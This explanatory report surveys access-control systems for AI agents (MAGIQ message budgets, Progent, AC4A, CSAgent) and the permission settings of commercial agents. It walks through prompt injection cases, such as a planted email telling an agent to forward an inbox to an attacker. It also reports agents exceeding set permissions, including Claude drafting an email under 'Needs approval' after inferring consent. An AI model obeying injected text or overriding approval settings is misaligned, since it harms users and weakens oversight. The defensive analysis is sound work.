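| Time | Up to 30 minutes | Each agent, if it is honest |

The Provider allows a session only if both users' rules permit it, and if their session limits differ, the lower one applies. If Alice lets her agent start 20 sessions with Carol's and Carol accepts 10, the agents can have 10. The Provider signs an authorization for each session, and Carol's agent refuses to start without one.

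The Provider counts sessions separately for each pair of agents. If Alice's rule matches the agents of 50 colleagues, her agent could start 20 sessions with each, or 1,000 in all, unless the colleagues have set lower limits. A one-to-many session limits the total number of messages, but only for a single task.

### A hash chain of length three

The Provider can count sessions because agents have to request each one. It can't count messages, which the agents send each other directly, so each agent has to check the other's count. Carol's agent needs proof of how many messages Alice has allowed her agent to send, and a way to tell when it has reached that limit. For both, MAGIQ uses a hash chain, a series of values in which each is the hash of the one before.

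Suppose Alice allows three messages in a session with Carol's agent. Her agent computes a starting value, s₀, and then three more:

s₁ = H(s₀, 1, session, Carol)

s₂ = H(s₁, 2, session, Carol)

s₃ = H(s₂, 3, session, Carol)

H is the hash function, "session" is the session's identifier and "Carol" is the identifier of Carol's agent. Software acting for Alice signs s₃ together with the number 3. Her agent then reveals the values in reverse order, one per message:

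| Message | Value revealed | What Carol's agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₂, along with s₃ | Alice's signature, and that H(s₂, 3, session, Carol) is s₃ |
| 2 | s₁ | That H(s₁, 2, session, Carol) is s₂ |
| 3 | s₀ | That H(s₀, 1, session, Carol) is s₁ |

The first message is signed, and checking each later message takes a single hash. The first message only sets up the session, so a budget of three messages leaves two for requests.

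To send a fourth message, Alice's agent would need a value that hashes to s₀, which is infeasible to find. It could compute a longer chain, but that chain would end in a different value, which Alice's software has not signed. The limit therefore depends on the software not signing chains longer than Alice's settings allow. Avizheh and colleagues assume that trusted hardware protects this software, which matters because in their experiments the user's software ran on the same machine as the agents. If someone who hijacked Alice's agent could also use her signing key, they could give the agent any budget.

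The identifiers tie the chain to one session. If Alice's agent used up its messages with Carol's agent and then offered the same chain to Bob's agent, Bob's agent would put its own identifier into the hash, get a different result and reject the message. Reusing the chain in a second session with Carol's agent would also fail, because the session identifier would be different. Without these identifiers, Alice's agent could use one signed chain to send three messages to each agent it was allowed to contact.

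The idea comes from a scheme for very small online payments. In *PayWord and MicroMint* (1996), the cryptographers Rivest and Shamir proposed that a customer sign the end of a hash chain and reveal one more value for each penny spent at a website. They wanted to avoid a signature for every penny because a typical workstation at the time could sign only two messages a second but could compute 20,000 hashes. Each chain worked with only one vendor.

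### Two budgets in one session

Carol's agent makes a chain for its replies, and Carol's software signs it. Suppose Alice allows ten messages and Carol allows six. After six replies, Carol's agent has no values left to reveal, so the session ends even though Alice's agent has some left. The effective budget is:

min(10, 6) = 6

This works as long as at least one agent is honest, because the honest one stops when the other's budget runs out. If both are corrupt, they can ignore the chains and talk without limit, and Avizheh and colleagues offer no guarantee for that case. If Alice's agent is corrupt, her limit on it therefore holds only when the other agent is honest. The limit protects Carol from being pestered, but it wouldn't stop Alice's agent from passing stolen files to an accomplice.

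Time limits are weaker still. Suppose Alice allows ten minutes and Carol allows an hour. Two honest agents would stop after ten minutes. But if Alice's agent goes rogue, it can ignore her limit, and Carol's agent will keep the session open for the full hour. Alice's limit fails when she most needs it because her signature covers the final value of the chain and the number of messages, but not the duration. If it also covered an expiry time, Carol's agent could enforce Alice's limit as well as Carol's.

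Alice can change her contact rules at any time, and the Provider applies them to new sessions. But Avizheh and colleagues describe no way for her to cancel a chain that her software has already signed. If she notices during a session that her agent is misbehaving, the agent can still send messages until it uses up its budget or the other agent ends the session. A small budget limits how much it can do in the meantime, as a low quota does in SAGA.

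### One signature for several sessions

Suppose Alice asks her agent to find a time for a meeting with four people and allows it twelve messages. The agent makes four chains of length three, one for each person's agent. If it used a single chain of length twelve, it could reveal the same value to both Bob's agent and Carol's, and neither could detect that the other had received it.

Alice's software could sign the four final values separately, but a Merkle tree lets it sign just once. Call the final values a, b, c and d. The software hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

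left = H(a, b)

right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

Alice's agent signs the root and the length of the chains. It then sends Carol's agent the signature and the values c, d and "left", where c is the final value of the chain for Carol's agent. Carol's agent computes H(c, d), hashes the result with "left" and checks that it gets the signed root. If anyone had changed c, the root would be different. Each doubling of the number of chains adds one value to this proof, so a tree of 1,024 chains needs ten values besides c.

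Alice's agent has to divide the budget before it starts. If Bob's agent agrees to the first suggestion and Carol's needs a long discussion, Alice's agent can't use the messages left over from Bob's agent for Carol's, because the chain made for Bob's agent works only with that agent. It could have set aside two chains for Carol's agent, but only if it had expected the discussion.

It also has to know whom it will contact, which is often unrealistic. Carol's agent might reply that her assistant keeps her diary, and Alice's agent would then need a chain for the assistant's agent. Avizheh and colleagues therefore propose that Alice's software create a set of one-time signing keys, build the Merkle tree from their public halves and give the private halves to the agent. The agent can then sign a new chain whenever it finds someone else to contact. But a corrupt agent could exceed the total by using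 the same key to sign chains for two different people, neither of whom could tell. They assume that secure record-keeping prevents this, which is a strong assumption because the agent that holds the keys is the one the budget has to restrain.

### What the proof establishes

The formal proofs for SAGA covered authentication and secrecy but not budgets. Avizheh and colleagues prove that MAGIQ enforces budgets too, using a method called universal composability. They describe an imaginary referee whom nobody can corrupt. The referee knows both users' policies, carries and counts every message, and ends the session when a budget runs out. They then show that an attacker can achieve no more against the real protocol than against the referee. The referee would not allow an eleventh message on a budget of ten, so the real protocol won't either, unless the attacker breaks the cryptography.

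"Composability" means that the result still holds when other protocols run at the same time. The proof for one-to-many sessions can therefore treat each one-to-one session inside them as already secure.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Users are trustworthy, and so are the software that signs for them and the authority that certifies their keys.
- The Provider follows the protocol, although it may try to learn what it can from the information it handles.
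- Attackers take over agents only before a session starts.
- Everyone has access to a trusted clock.
- Nobody can forge the signatures, and the outputs of the hash function behave like random numbers.

The assumption about when attacks happen is the hardest to accept for agents built on language models, because an agent may be sound when a session begins and fall for a prompt injection in the third message. The budget would probably still hold, since Alice's software has already signed the chain and Carol's agent is still counting. But the proof doesn't cover this case, which is one of the most likely ways for an agent to go wrong.

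The Provider is another weak point. Laws and colleagues showed how much damage a dishonest Provider could do in SAGA. In MAGIQ, a dishonest Provider couldn't lengthen a chain that Alice's software had signed, but it could presumably authorize sessions that her rules forbid. Even an honest Provider learns which agents contact each other, and the proof does not limit what it can infer from this.

For one-to-many sessions, the proof covers a corrupt coordinator dealing with honest agents and an honest coordinator dealing with corrupt ones, but not a coordinator that conspires with some of the agents. It also excludes any other agents that those agents contact. If Bob's agent asks another agent to search his calendar, Alice's budget doesn't cover their conversation. Avizheh and colleagues leave the complete proof for plans that change along the way to a longer version of the paper.

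### The cost of quantum-resistant signatures

MAGIQ's signatures are designed to withstand quantum computers. SAGA uses elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) calls such machines "a significant threat" to widely used cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the order gives federal agencies until the end of 2031 to move the signatures in their most important systems to quantum-resistant methods. The previous target for the whole transition was 2035. Someone who could forge Alice's signature could write budgets in her name, and her genuine signatures would no longer be good evidence of what she had allowed. MAGIQ therefore signs budgets with XMSS, a cautious choice because its security depends only on hash functions and newer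 designs have had less testing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, another quantum-resistant signature scheme, though it affects no system in use. MAGIQ still carries some of this risk because its encrypted connections use newer methods.

Avizheh and colleagues compared the costs with SAGA's:

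| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a user (user's side) | 0.002 seconds | 36.2 seconds |
| Registering an agent (user's side) | 0.015 seconds | 36.0 seconds |
| Each message (initiating agent) | 1.44 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Each message (receiving agent) | 0.26 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Data sent to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Time added to a task | 0.165 seconds | 0.176 seconds |

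Registration is slow because XMSS prepares a large tree of one-time keys in advance. Registering Alice and five agents would take her computer more than three and a half minutes. The tests used a 16-core workstation, so an ordinary laptop might take longer. But she has to do this only once, and the Provider's share of the work is much quicker than in SAGA.

MAGIQ needs less computation per message than SAGA because it checks a hash instead of decrypting and validating a token. This makes almost no difference to the time a whole task takes, since nearly 0.16 of the 0.176 seconds that MAGIQ adds is the round trip to the Provider, which SAGA needs too. With one coordinator and two other agents, the added time was 0.336 seconds. Even in the fastest calendar run, in which the language model took just over seven seconds, MAGIQ accounted for about 2 per cent of the total.

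The extra data is a better reason to avoid very small budgets. Sending 100 messages in sessions of ten takes ten set-ups, or almost 900 KB. One message per session would take nearly 9 MB, compared with about 200 KB in SAGA. That is tolerable on an office network but wasteful for a device with a poor connection.

These experiments measured time and bandwidth. Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against misbehaving agents, but Avizheh and colleagues reported no such tests for MAGIQ, so the evidence that it enforces budgets comes from the design and the proof.

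### What budgets cannot express

Like SAGA's quotas, MAGIQ's budgets don't restrict what a message contains. Alice's agent could send her entire diary to Carol's agent in one message, and any budget that allows a request also allows a harmful one.

Hash chains suit payments better than agents' messages because every penny is worth the same. Rivest and Shamir acknowledged that a payment in their scheme doesn't specify what it is for, so a dishonest website could take the money and send nothing. They accepted this because the customer would lose about as much as someone whose coin gets stuck in a candy machine. One message from an agent can do its user far more harm.

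Budgets are good at stopping repetition. If two agents get stuck thanking each other, or one keeps asking a question that the other can't answer, the session ends when the messages run out. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, also recommend budgets for stopping runaway loops, but they warn that a budget that is too tight can disrupt legitimate work. In the calendar conversation that Syros and colleagues printed, the initiating agent sent five messages. A budget of four would have cut the conversation short, perhaps after the agents had agreed on two o'clock but before either user had an invitation. Alice would have to guess how many messages a task needs, and a cautious guess could end the session before the task is finished.

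Budzyn and colleagues also suggest that agents use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the tasks they pass on comply with a rule about content, without revealing that content. For example, Alice's rule could require every calendar request to consist of a date, a time and a place, so that a request could not include the diary. However, they point out that false or malicious content passes the check if it complies with the rule, so her agent could still propose a meeting that she never wanted. Generating the proofs may also be too slow for some tasks.

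MAGIQ also shares SAGA's restriction to contact between agents, so Alice's agent could delete her calendar without spending a single message.

### What attribution adds afterwards

When a budget fails to prevent harm, people may want to know who was responsible. Avizheh and colleagues give the example of a malicious agent that asks an innocent one to carry out a step in writing attack code. They want the innocent agent to be able to prove where the request came from, so that the malicious agent's user can be held legally responsible. They list this ability among MAGIQ's properties and describe each message as publicly verifiable evidence of its sender.

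The protocol MAGIQ specifies provides less than this. Suppose Alice's agent makes such a request to Carol's. Alice's agent signs only the opening message, which contains the session details but not the request. Every later message carries a chain value and a tag, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key that the two agents share. The tag convinces Carol's agent, which knows that it didn't write the message itself. It shouldn't convince a court, because Carol's agent has the same key and could have computed a valid tag for any text.

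The chain value doesn't solve this problem because it isn't tied to the message's content. At best, it shows that Alice's agent sent a third message, and even that is doubtful. When the budget runs out, Carol's agent checks the starting value by computing it from the identifiers of the session and the two agents, with no secret key. It could therefore have computed the same value at the beginning and worked out the whole chain.

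The proof doesn't settle the matter either, because its formal model defines accountability as identifying the corrupt agent that caused a session to abort, for instance by sending an invalid message. A properly formatted request for attack code, sent within budget, would not cause an abort.

Signing the content of every message would be a better solution. Budzyn and colleagues recommend a signed envelope for each message, which would also show whether an agent had altered the message before passing it on. In MAGIQ, the set-up steps that include a signature take less than five milliseconds each, so signing every message would add little time to a task that lasts several seconds. Alice would have to generate new one-time keys more often, because the agent would use them up sooner.

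Carol could then show who sent the request and that her own agent had not made it up. This might help Alice too, since she might first learn of her agent's behaviour from a complaint with the signed message attached. Alice would still need records of what her agent had read to show that a prompt injection caused the request.

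## Permission rules for tools and data: Progent and AC4A

SAGA and MAGIQ don't cover what an agent does with mail, files or a calendar. To limit that, a user needs rules about tools. An agent deletes a message or books a flight by making a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments such as a recipient or a date. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a program between the agent and its tools to check every call against a list of rules. The check involves no language model, so a prompt injection that changes what the agent attempts doesn't change how the program applies the rules.

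### One rule, two calls

Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can require an exact value, set a maximum or specify a text pattern. Progent checks the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and blocks any call that no rule covers. It can then stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or send the agent an error message. By default, Shi and colleagues use the error message, which contains the reason for the refusal and an instruction to finish the task some other way.

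In the paper's example, a user (apparently also called Alice) asks her agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise her recent mail and post the summary to her on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection, an instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. By this point, one of the rules in force lets the agent send a Slack message to "alice", whatever the message contains.

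The agent first follows the injected instruction and calls the email tool, with Eve as the recipient and the inbox as the body. No rule mentions that tool, so the program blocks the call and returns the error message. The agent then goes back to its task and calls the Slack tool, with "alice" as the recipient and the summary as the body. The program allows this call because the tool and the recipient both match the rule, but it would have blocked a Slack message to anyone else.

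The rule would also have allowed a wrong or misleading summary, because it sets no condition on the body. And the program checks each call separately, so a rule, like Alice's delegation token, can limit the price of a plane ticket but not how many tickets the agent buys.

### Updating the rules during a task

When Alice makes her request, nobody knows which tools the to-do list will require. A language model therefore writes the first policy from her request and the list of available tools. This policy allows only one call, a search for the email with that sender and subject. After the agent reads the to-do list, the model proposes adding permission to read recent mail, look up Alice's Slack details and send Slack messages. When the agent finds her Slack name, the model proposes limiting those messages to "alice".

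The model bases these proposals on text that an attacker may have written, so Progent does not simply accept them. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. To check this, an SMT solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) looks for a call that only the new policy would allow. If there is none, the update takes effect automatically. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes other permissions. Limiting Slack messages to "alice" is a narrowing. Adding the three tools is an expansion, as adding permission to email Eve would be.

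Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement". Confinement does not guarantee that the agent can finish its task. If an injection got the model to drop the Slack rule, the agent could not post the summary until someone approved restoring the rule.

### How well Progent blocks attacks

Shi and colleagues' main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, and hides prompt injections in the text that tools return. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran the agent and wrote the policies.

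| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Careful human review of the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, automatic approval reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents still completed about as many of their users' tasks as before.

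Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it saw anything untrusted. Approving every expansion, which was meant to represent a careless user, let through only slightly more attacks than denying every expansion. Attacks designed to make the model loosen the policy did little better than ordinary ones. The model seems to have been fairly good at ignoring them, but nothing guarantees that it will be when approval is automatic.

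The zero for human review depends partly on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would never let the agent send money to just anyone and would reject an attacker's address. They also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent is not meant to stop an agent from choosing badly among permitted options.

Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, so reviewing them may take little effort. However, this share does not show how many requests a user would have to review per task. The test also used a standing policy that allowed harmless read-only tools from the start, which probably reduced the number of expansions.

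### Permissions over resources in AC4A

A Progent rule for a calendar tool does not apply when the agent opens the same calendar in a web browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the resource, so permission to read the June calendar applies whether the agent uses the tool or the browser.

Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In the calendar's tree, years contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading, writing or creating. For example, "read Year(2026)::Month(June)" lets the agent see every day in June 2026 but not add a meeting.

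The application also supplies two functions. The first takes a call and returns the permissions it needs. The second calculates what is still missing:

resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining

Suppose Alice's agent has permission to read her calendar for June and requests her events from 15 June to 15 July. If permissions cover whole months, the call needs both June and July. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call needs, which leaves July, so it refuses the call and shows Alice that July is missing. If she adds July, the call goes through. Using whole months keeps her list of permissions short, but it gives the agent access to 61 days of her calendar when it needs only 31.

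Alice can choose a permission from the tree or describe it in ordinary language, as in one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule". A language model turns this into a permission to read the calendar for that month, which she can correct before it takes effect. She has to notice any mistake, as with the plain-English policies that South and colleagues proposed, but one line about a calendar is easier to check than a long policy.

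After a refusal, the agent can ask for permission or look for a way around it. AC4A can also have a model work out which permission is missing, then wait for the user to approve it. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, the model grants the permission itself. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" apart from the log it keeps, because an agent can get access to a resource just by trying to use it.

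Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A on a flight booking using Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent could not read July or create an event on 29 June. It later needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to see the user's card details. For an agent using a browser, AC4A hides the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it. But any part that nobody has linked to a permission stays visible, whereas Progent blocks what its rules don't cover. There is also less evidence for AC4A than for Progent, because Sharma and Grossman triggered the refusals themselves and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

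### When removing a permission does not end access

Suppose Alice lets her agent read her calendar for October 2026 because she is planning a conference. Later she lets it read all of 2026 to find dates for a holiday. Both permissions stay on her list. After the conference she removes the October permission, but the agent can still read October because the 2026 permission includes it. If she removed the 2026 permission instead, the agent could still read October under the first permission.

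AC4A warns Alice about this overlap only if she grants the 2026 permission first, in which case it marks a new permission for October as redundant. Otherwise, Sharma and Grossman leave it to the user to keep track. AC4A could also use its function for finding missing permissions when Alice removes October, by subtracting the agent's other permissions from the one she is removing. Since 2026 covers October, nothing would remain, and AC4A could warn her that the agent still has access.

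If she wants to keep only October private, she has to remove both permissions and grant access to the other eleven months, because a permission for a year always includes all its months. A rule forbidding access to October would be simpler, and in Progent it would override any rules that allow access.

Permissions in AC4A also last until the user removes them. If Alice lets the agent change her calendar for 29 June to move a meeting, the agent can later use the same permission to delete her dentist appointment that day. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use, but someone would have to decide which ones should expire.

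### Should developers or users write the rules?

In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) describe CSAgent, a system in which developers write the rules. Gong and colleagues wanted to avoid frequent confirmations, and they distrusted policies that a model writes afresh for each task. When they had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero, the policies' average similarity was only about 0.76.

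With CSAgent, developers use a language model to predict why users might want each function, and prepare conditions for each reason. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete a file only if it is old enough and in a temporary folder. If the user wants to delete a particular file, they must have mentioned that file in the request. If the user wants to delete duplicates, there must be a recent backup. While the agent runs, a model picks the reason that best fits the user's request, and ordinary software checks the conditions. If they are not met, CSAgent can ask the user or guide the agent towards a permitted action.

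This reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.18 to 1.97 per cent. Gong and colleagues report blocking 99.36 per cent of attacks overall, but that is a geometric mean across three benchmarks, and the ordinary average is about 98.9 per cent. Agents also completed less work. Under attack on AgentDojo, they finished 35 per cent of their users' tasks, compared with 54 per cent without CSAgent. This was mostly because the policies treated information from email and the web as untrusted, and the test ended a task at the first refusal. In real use CSAgent could ask the user instead, which would bring back some of the confirmations it was designed to avoid.

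The results don't show whether CSAgent is safer than Progent. The two were tested with different models, and CSAgent's only failures on AgentDojo were in the travel tasks, where Shi and colleagues had left out two attacks when they tested Progent.

Developers have a good claim to write the rules because they know what their tools do. Everyone who uses an application with CSAgent gets the same policy, so a developer who corrects a mistake corrects it for all of them. Some rules also have to restrain the user. Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that a customer service agent can't let each customer decide what it may do. For example, users of Meta's support bot tricked it into resetting other people's passwords.

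But a developer doesn't know what a particular user wants. Michael and Roesner give the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport. CSAgent's predicted reasons would not distinguish between these two people, since both want to book a trip.

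It is probably best for developers to describe what each call does and for users to decide whether to allow it. AC4A works roughly this way, but the user still depends on the developer's description. If the user has allowed access to January, and a calendar reports that a call reads January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A will let the call through. Michael and Roesner do not count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic, because it relies on functions that the tools' developers write and that may themselves use AI.

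Progent lets organisations, developers and users each write standing rules, and ranks their policies by priority. It consults a lower-ranking policy only if the higher-ranking one neither allows nor forbids a tool call. A developer who ranks above Alice can therefore forbid a tool that she wants to use, which is sometimes necessary. But if the developer's policy explicitly allows a tool, her rule against it has no effect. For Alice to stay in control, either the developer's rules should only forbid tools, or her own prohibitions should be checked first.

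Users also need to be able to revise their rules, but only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly allow this. Finding out whether people write useful rules requires experiments.

### What remains difficult

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several problems that would remain even if the right person wrote every rule.

The permissions an agent needs depend on how it decides to do the task. For example, it could prepare a report from approved records on the user's own computer, or send a larger set of data to an outside analysis service. Granting only what the second plan needs follows the principle of least privilege for that plan, but still exposes data unnecessarily. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and request more only if it finds none. This requires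 a way to judge whether the local report would be good enough.

Agents also read text from sources with different amounts of authority. Suppose Alice asks her agent to send the report to a partner company's usual contact. The agent can look up that contact in the company directory, but a note in one of the files may contain an instruction to copy in somebody else. Using the directory fills in a detail Alice left open, whereas following the note would add a recipient she never approved. Limiting a source to "yes" or "no" does not solve this, because a "yes" is enough to release a confidential draft if the question is whether someone has approved it. In Shi and colleagues' example, the agent received both the email Alice had told it to follow and an attacker's email through its email tools.

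A restriction can also disappear between the user's approval and the action. Suppose Alice approves sending one summary to Carol, but the system turns this into a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service can check the credential correctly and still send the summary to Bob. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) shows that losing a permission in translation makes a policy stricter, while losing a restriction makes it looser. A system that cannot express one of Alice's restrictions should therefore refuse the action.

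Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would describe what data a tool call may read or send, who may receive that data and what else the call may change. The enforcement program would compare these effects with the policy. If a tool began forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments, a rule like Progent's would still match, but an up-to-date contract would list the new recipient. Someone would have to keep the contracts accurate, including for services whose code they can't inspect.

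Finally, events during a task can make a permission out of date. If Alice allows one purchase and her agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item, she may end up with two items. The same can happen if a shop is slow to reply and the agent orders again. A shared record can prevent this by reserving the purchase before any agent places an order and giving every attempt the same identifier. However, an agent that gets no reply may switch to another shop or split the order, and the second shop would not recognise the identifier.

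Revoking the permission won't cancel an order the agent has already placed unless the seller cooperates. If nobody knows whether the order went through, Zhou and Zhang propose to keep counting it against Alice's limit until the seller confirms what happened.

### Which kinds of flexibility weaken enforcement

A policy is flexible if it can suit different tasks and circumstances and the user can revise it when those change. Much of this flexibility does not weaken enforcement. Alice can add or remove permissions as often as she likes, as long as the agent cannot make the changes for her. Conditions on recipients or amounts make a policy both more flexible and more precise. For example, Alice can let the agent make purchases under $200 without giving it unlimited access to her money.

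Leaving choices to the agent weakens a policy, but only within limits. If Alice allows the report to go to either Carol or Bob, a prompt injection may influence which of them gets it. Wei and Xiong prove that, in their model of access control, text the agent reads can affect its choice among permitted effects but can't add new ones. The proof assumes that the descriptions of effects are accurate and that every effect passes through a checkpoint. They have not yet measured how a deployed system performs.

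Enforcement is also weaker when a language model helps decide which rule applies. In CSAgent, a model picks the user's reason based on the user's own request. This gives attackers little opportunity to interfere, but the model can still misread the request and apply the wrong conditions.

The most dangerous kind of flexibility is letting the system add permissions without the user's approval, as AC4A's YOLO mode does. Never adding permissions avoids this, but it can make the agent useless. In Shi and colleagues' example, the agent would have found Alice's to-do list but been unable to do any of the tasks on it.

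## The permission settings of five commercial agents

Most people who use an agent will never write a rule like Progent's. They choose from the settings in a commercial product, which usually either have the user approve actions one at a time or let a second model decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) counts the controls in 21 agent systems in commercial or public use in April 2026. Fourteen accepted policies, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 16 had settings for what the agent could access.

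Those counts don't show whether the settings do what users expect. Michael and Roesner tried the settings of five products in May and June 2026. They also reviewed 21 research systems (not the same 21 mentioned earlier) that let permissions vary by user.

### How rules are specified, derived and enforced

Michael and Roesner divide a permission system into three parts. Specification is how users state what they want. Derivation is how the system turns that into a rule it can apply. Enforcement is how the system detects an action that breaks the rule.

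Each part can leave the user with more or less control. A system might ask the user for nothing, accept a sentence in plain English, offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", or accept detailed rules. It might then have a model guess the rule from the user's request or translate what the user wrote, or it might apply the user's rule exactly as written. Enforcement might depend on the agent following the rule, on a second model, on ordinary software, or on the user deciding on each action as it comes up.

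| System | Specification | Derivation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Detailed rules | Uses the rules as written | Ordinary software |
| CSAgent | None by the user | A model predicts the rule | Ordinary software |
| AC4A | Plain English or fixed choices | A model predicts or translates, or the choice applies as made | Functions supplied by each tool's developer |
| Claude chatbot | Fixed choices | A model predicts some permissions | Software, a second model or the user |

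Translating a rule and enforcing it can fail separately. Suppose Alice writes "don't email clients at the weekend" and a model translates this into a ban on Sundays. Ordinary software will enforce that ban exactly, so emails will still go out on Saturdays. If the translation is right but a second model enforces it, that model may allow an urgent email on a Saturday because it infers that Alice would have wanted it sent.

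### What the research systems lack

Twelve of the 21 research systems kept the user's effort low, mostly by accepting rules in plain English or predicting them. Eleven based their rules on formal methods, which define precisely what a rule means. Twelve enforced rules deterministically, without relying on a model's judgement to detect violations. Five combined low effort with deterministic enforcement and two combined low effort with formal rules, but none had all three.

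Michael and Roesner think the overlaps make it technically possible to build a system with all three. They may be right, but no formal method can show that a model understood Alice's sentence about weekends, so she would still have to check the translation.

None of the 21 verified its enforcement, that is, proved that the code that blocks actions has no mistakes. Two came with formal analyses of their designs, but not of their code. Michael and Roesner argue that verification would be worth the effort because enforcement code is a small part of an agent, and a guarantee about it would hold however the rest of the agent behaved.

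Six of the ten systems, including Progent and AC4A, clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two others allow changes only between sessions, so a user who sees an agent misusing a permission during a long job can't revoke it until the job ends. The remaining two, one of which is CSAgent, update their rules based on which actions the user allows or denies, but the user can't prevent or reverse these updates. If Alice once lets such a system give her phone number to a hotel, it might treat that as permission to give it to every hotel.

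Some of the remaining systems might allow changes that their papers don't describe. Researchers usually test prototypes on short tasks, so they can easily leave out revocation. People who use a product for years need it much more, because they may change jobs or fall out with a client.

### Five products in May and June 2026

Michael and Roesner set up each product with a new account in a clean environment and looked through its menus. Where they could, they connected a Gmail account made for the experiment or granted access to a folder, then asked the agent to do a task that required that access, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated this under each available setting. Then they withdrew the permission and asked again, to see whether the agent still had access.

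| Product | What the user could choose | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | "Needs approval" sometimes meant approval by a model |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Whether to grant access when asked | Users could not withdraw folder access in the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Whether to approve each action | Users could not approve anything in advance |
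| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It used Gmail without permission |
| Codex (desktop) | Approval prompts or automated review | Automated review applied to every tool in a session |

Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked it for an email. Claude created the draft without asking them, and the browser's log showed that the system had marked the action as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

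A draft does no harm, and they had asked for one, so this was hardly overreach. But a user who picks "Needs approval" expects to be asked, and cannot know which actions will go ahead without a prompt. Users also could not turn this automated review off, except by blocking the tool.

The problem with Cowork was that permissions were hard to revoke. A new session started without the permissions granted in earlier ones, but the old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept theirs. If Alice let Cowork delete files from a folder in May and reopened the conversation in August to look something up, the agent could still delete files there. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent remedies were the computer's own access controls, where it had them, or uninstalling the app.

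In ChatGPT's chat mode, the user had to approve every action that a permission covered. But in agent mode, the model controlled a browser on a remote computer and could use the same kind of Gmail account without any permission settings. AC4A was designed to close this kind of gap.

Codex was the most open about automated review, which was off by default and which users could turn on or off at any time. But users couldn't have a model review file edits while they approved emails themselves in the same session.

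All five products are closed-source, so Michael and Roesner could see only what a user sees, and they tested products from just two companies. Zhang and Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a wider survey of 18 web agents, found similar problems. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, permissions were too coarse, options for revoking them were missing or deceptive, and what users approved on screen differed from the access the system then had. For example, Alice might approve access to one email while the connection lets the agent read her whole mailbox.

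On continuing control, the commercial products still did better than most of the research systems, because they generally let users change their settings later.

### Changes since the walkthroughs

Anthropic has since made automated review, called auto mode in its coding agent Claude Code, the default for its agents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. An update on 22 October extended this to most Claude apps from the following week. Users can switch back, and a company's administrators can choose a different default. The new default is more transparent than a model acting behind a setting called "Needs approval", but users who never open the settings now get fewer questions. The update doesn't mention any way to withdraw Cowork's access to a folder.

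According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. Users can also choose a manual mode, a planning mode or a mode that bypasses permission checks. A project's settings files can't turn on auto mode or the bypass mode. This is a sensible precaution, because people often run Claude Code on projects that somebody else wrote.

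Some of Anthropic's other current help pages are undated. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes (approve manually, approve automatically, skip all approvals) and gives automatic approval as the default in Cowork's side panel. For connections to services such as email, Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone, and individual users can't override the choice.

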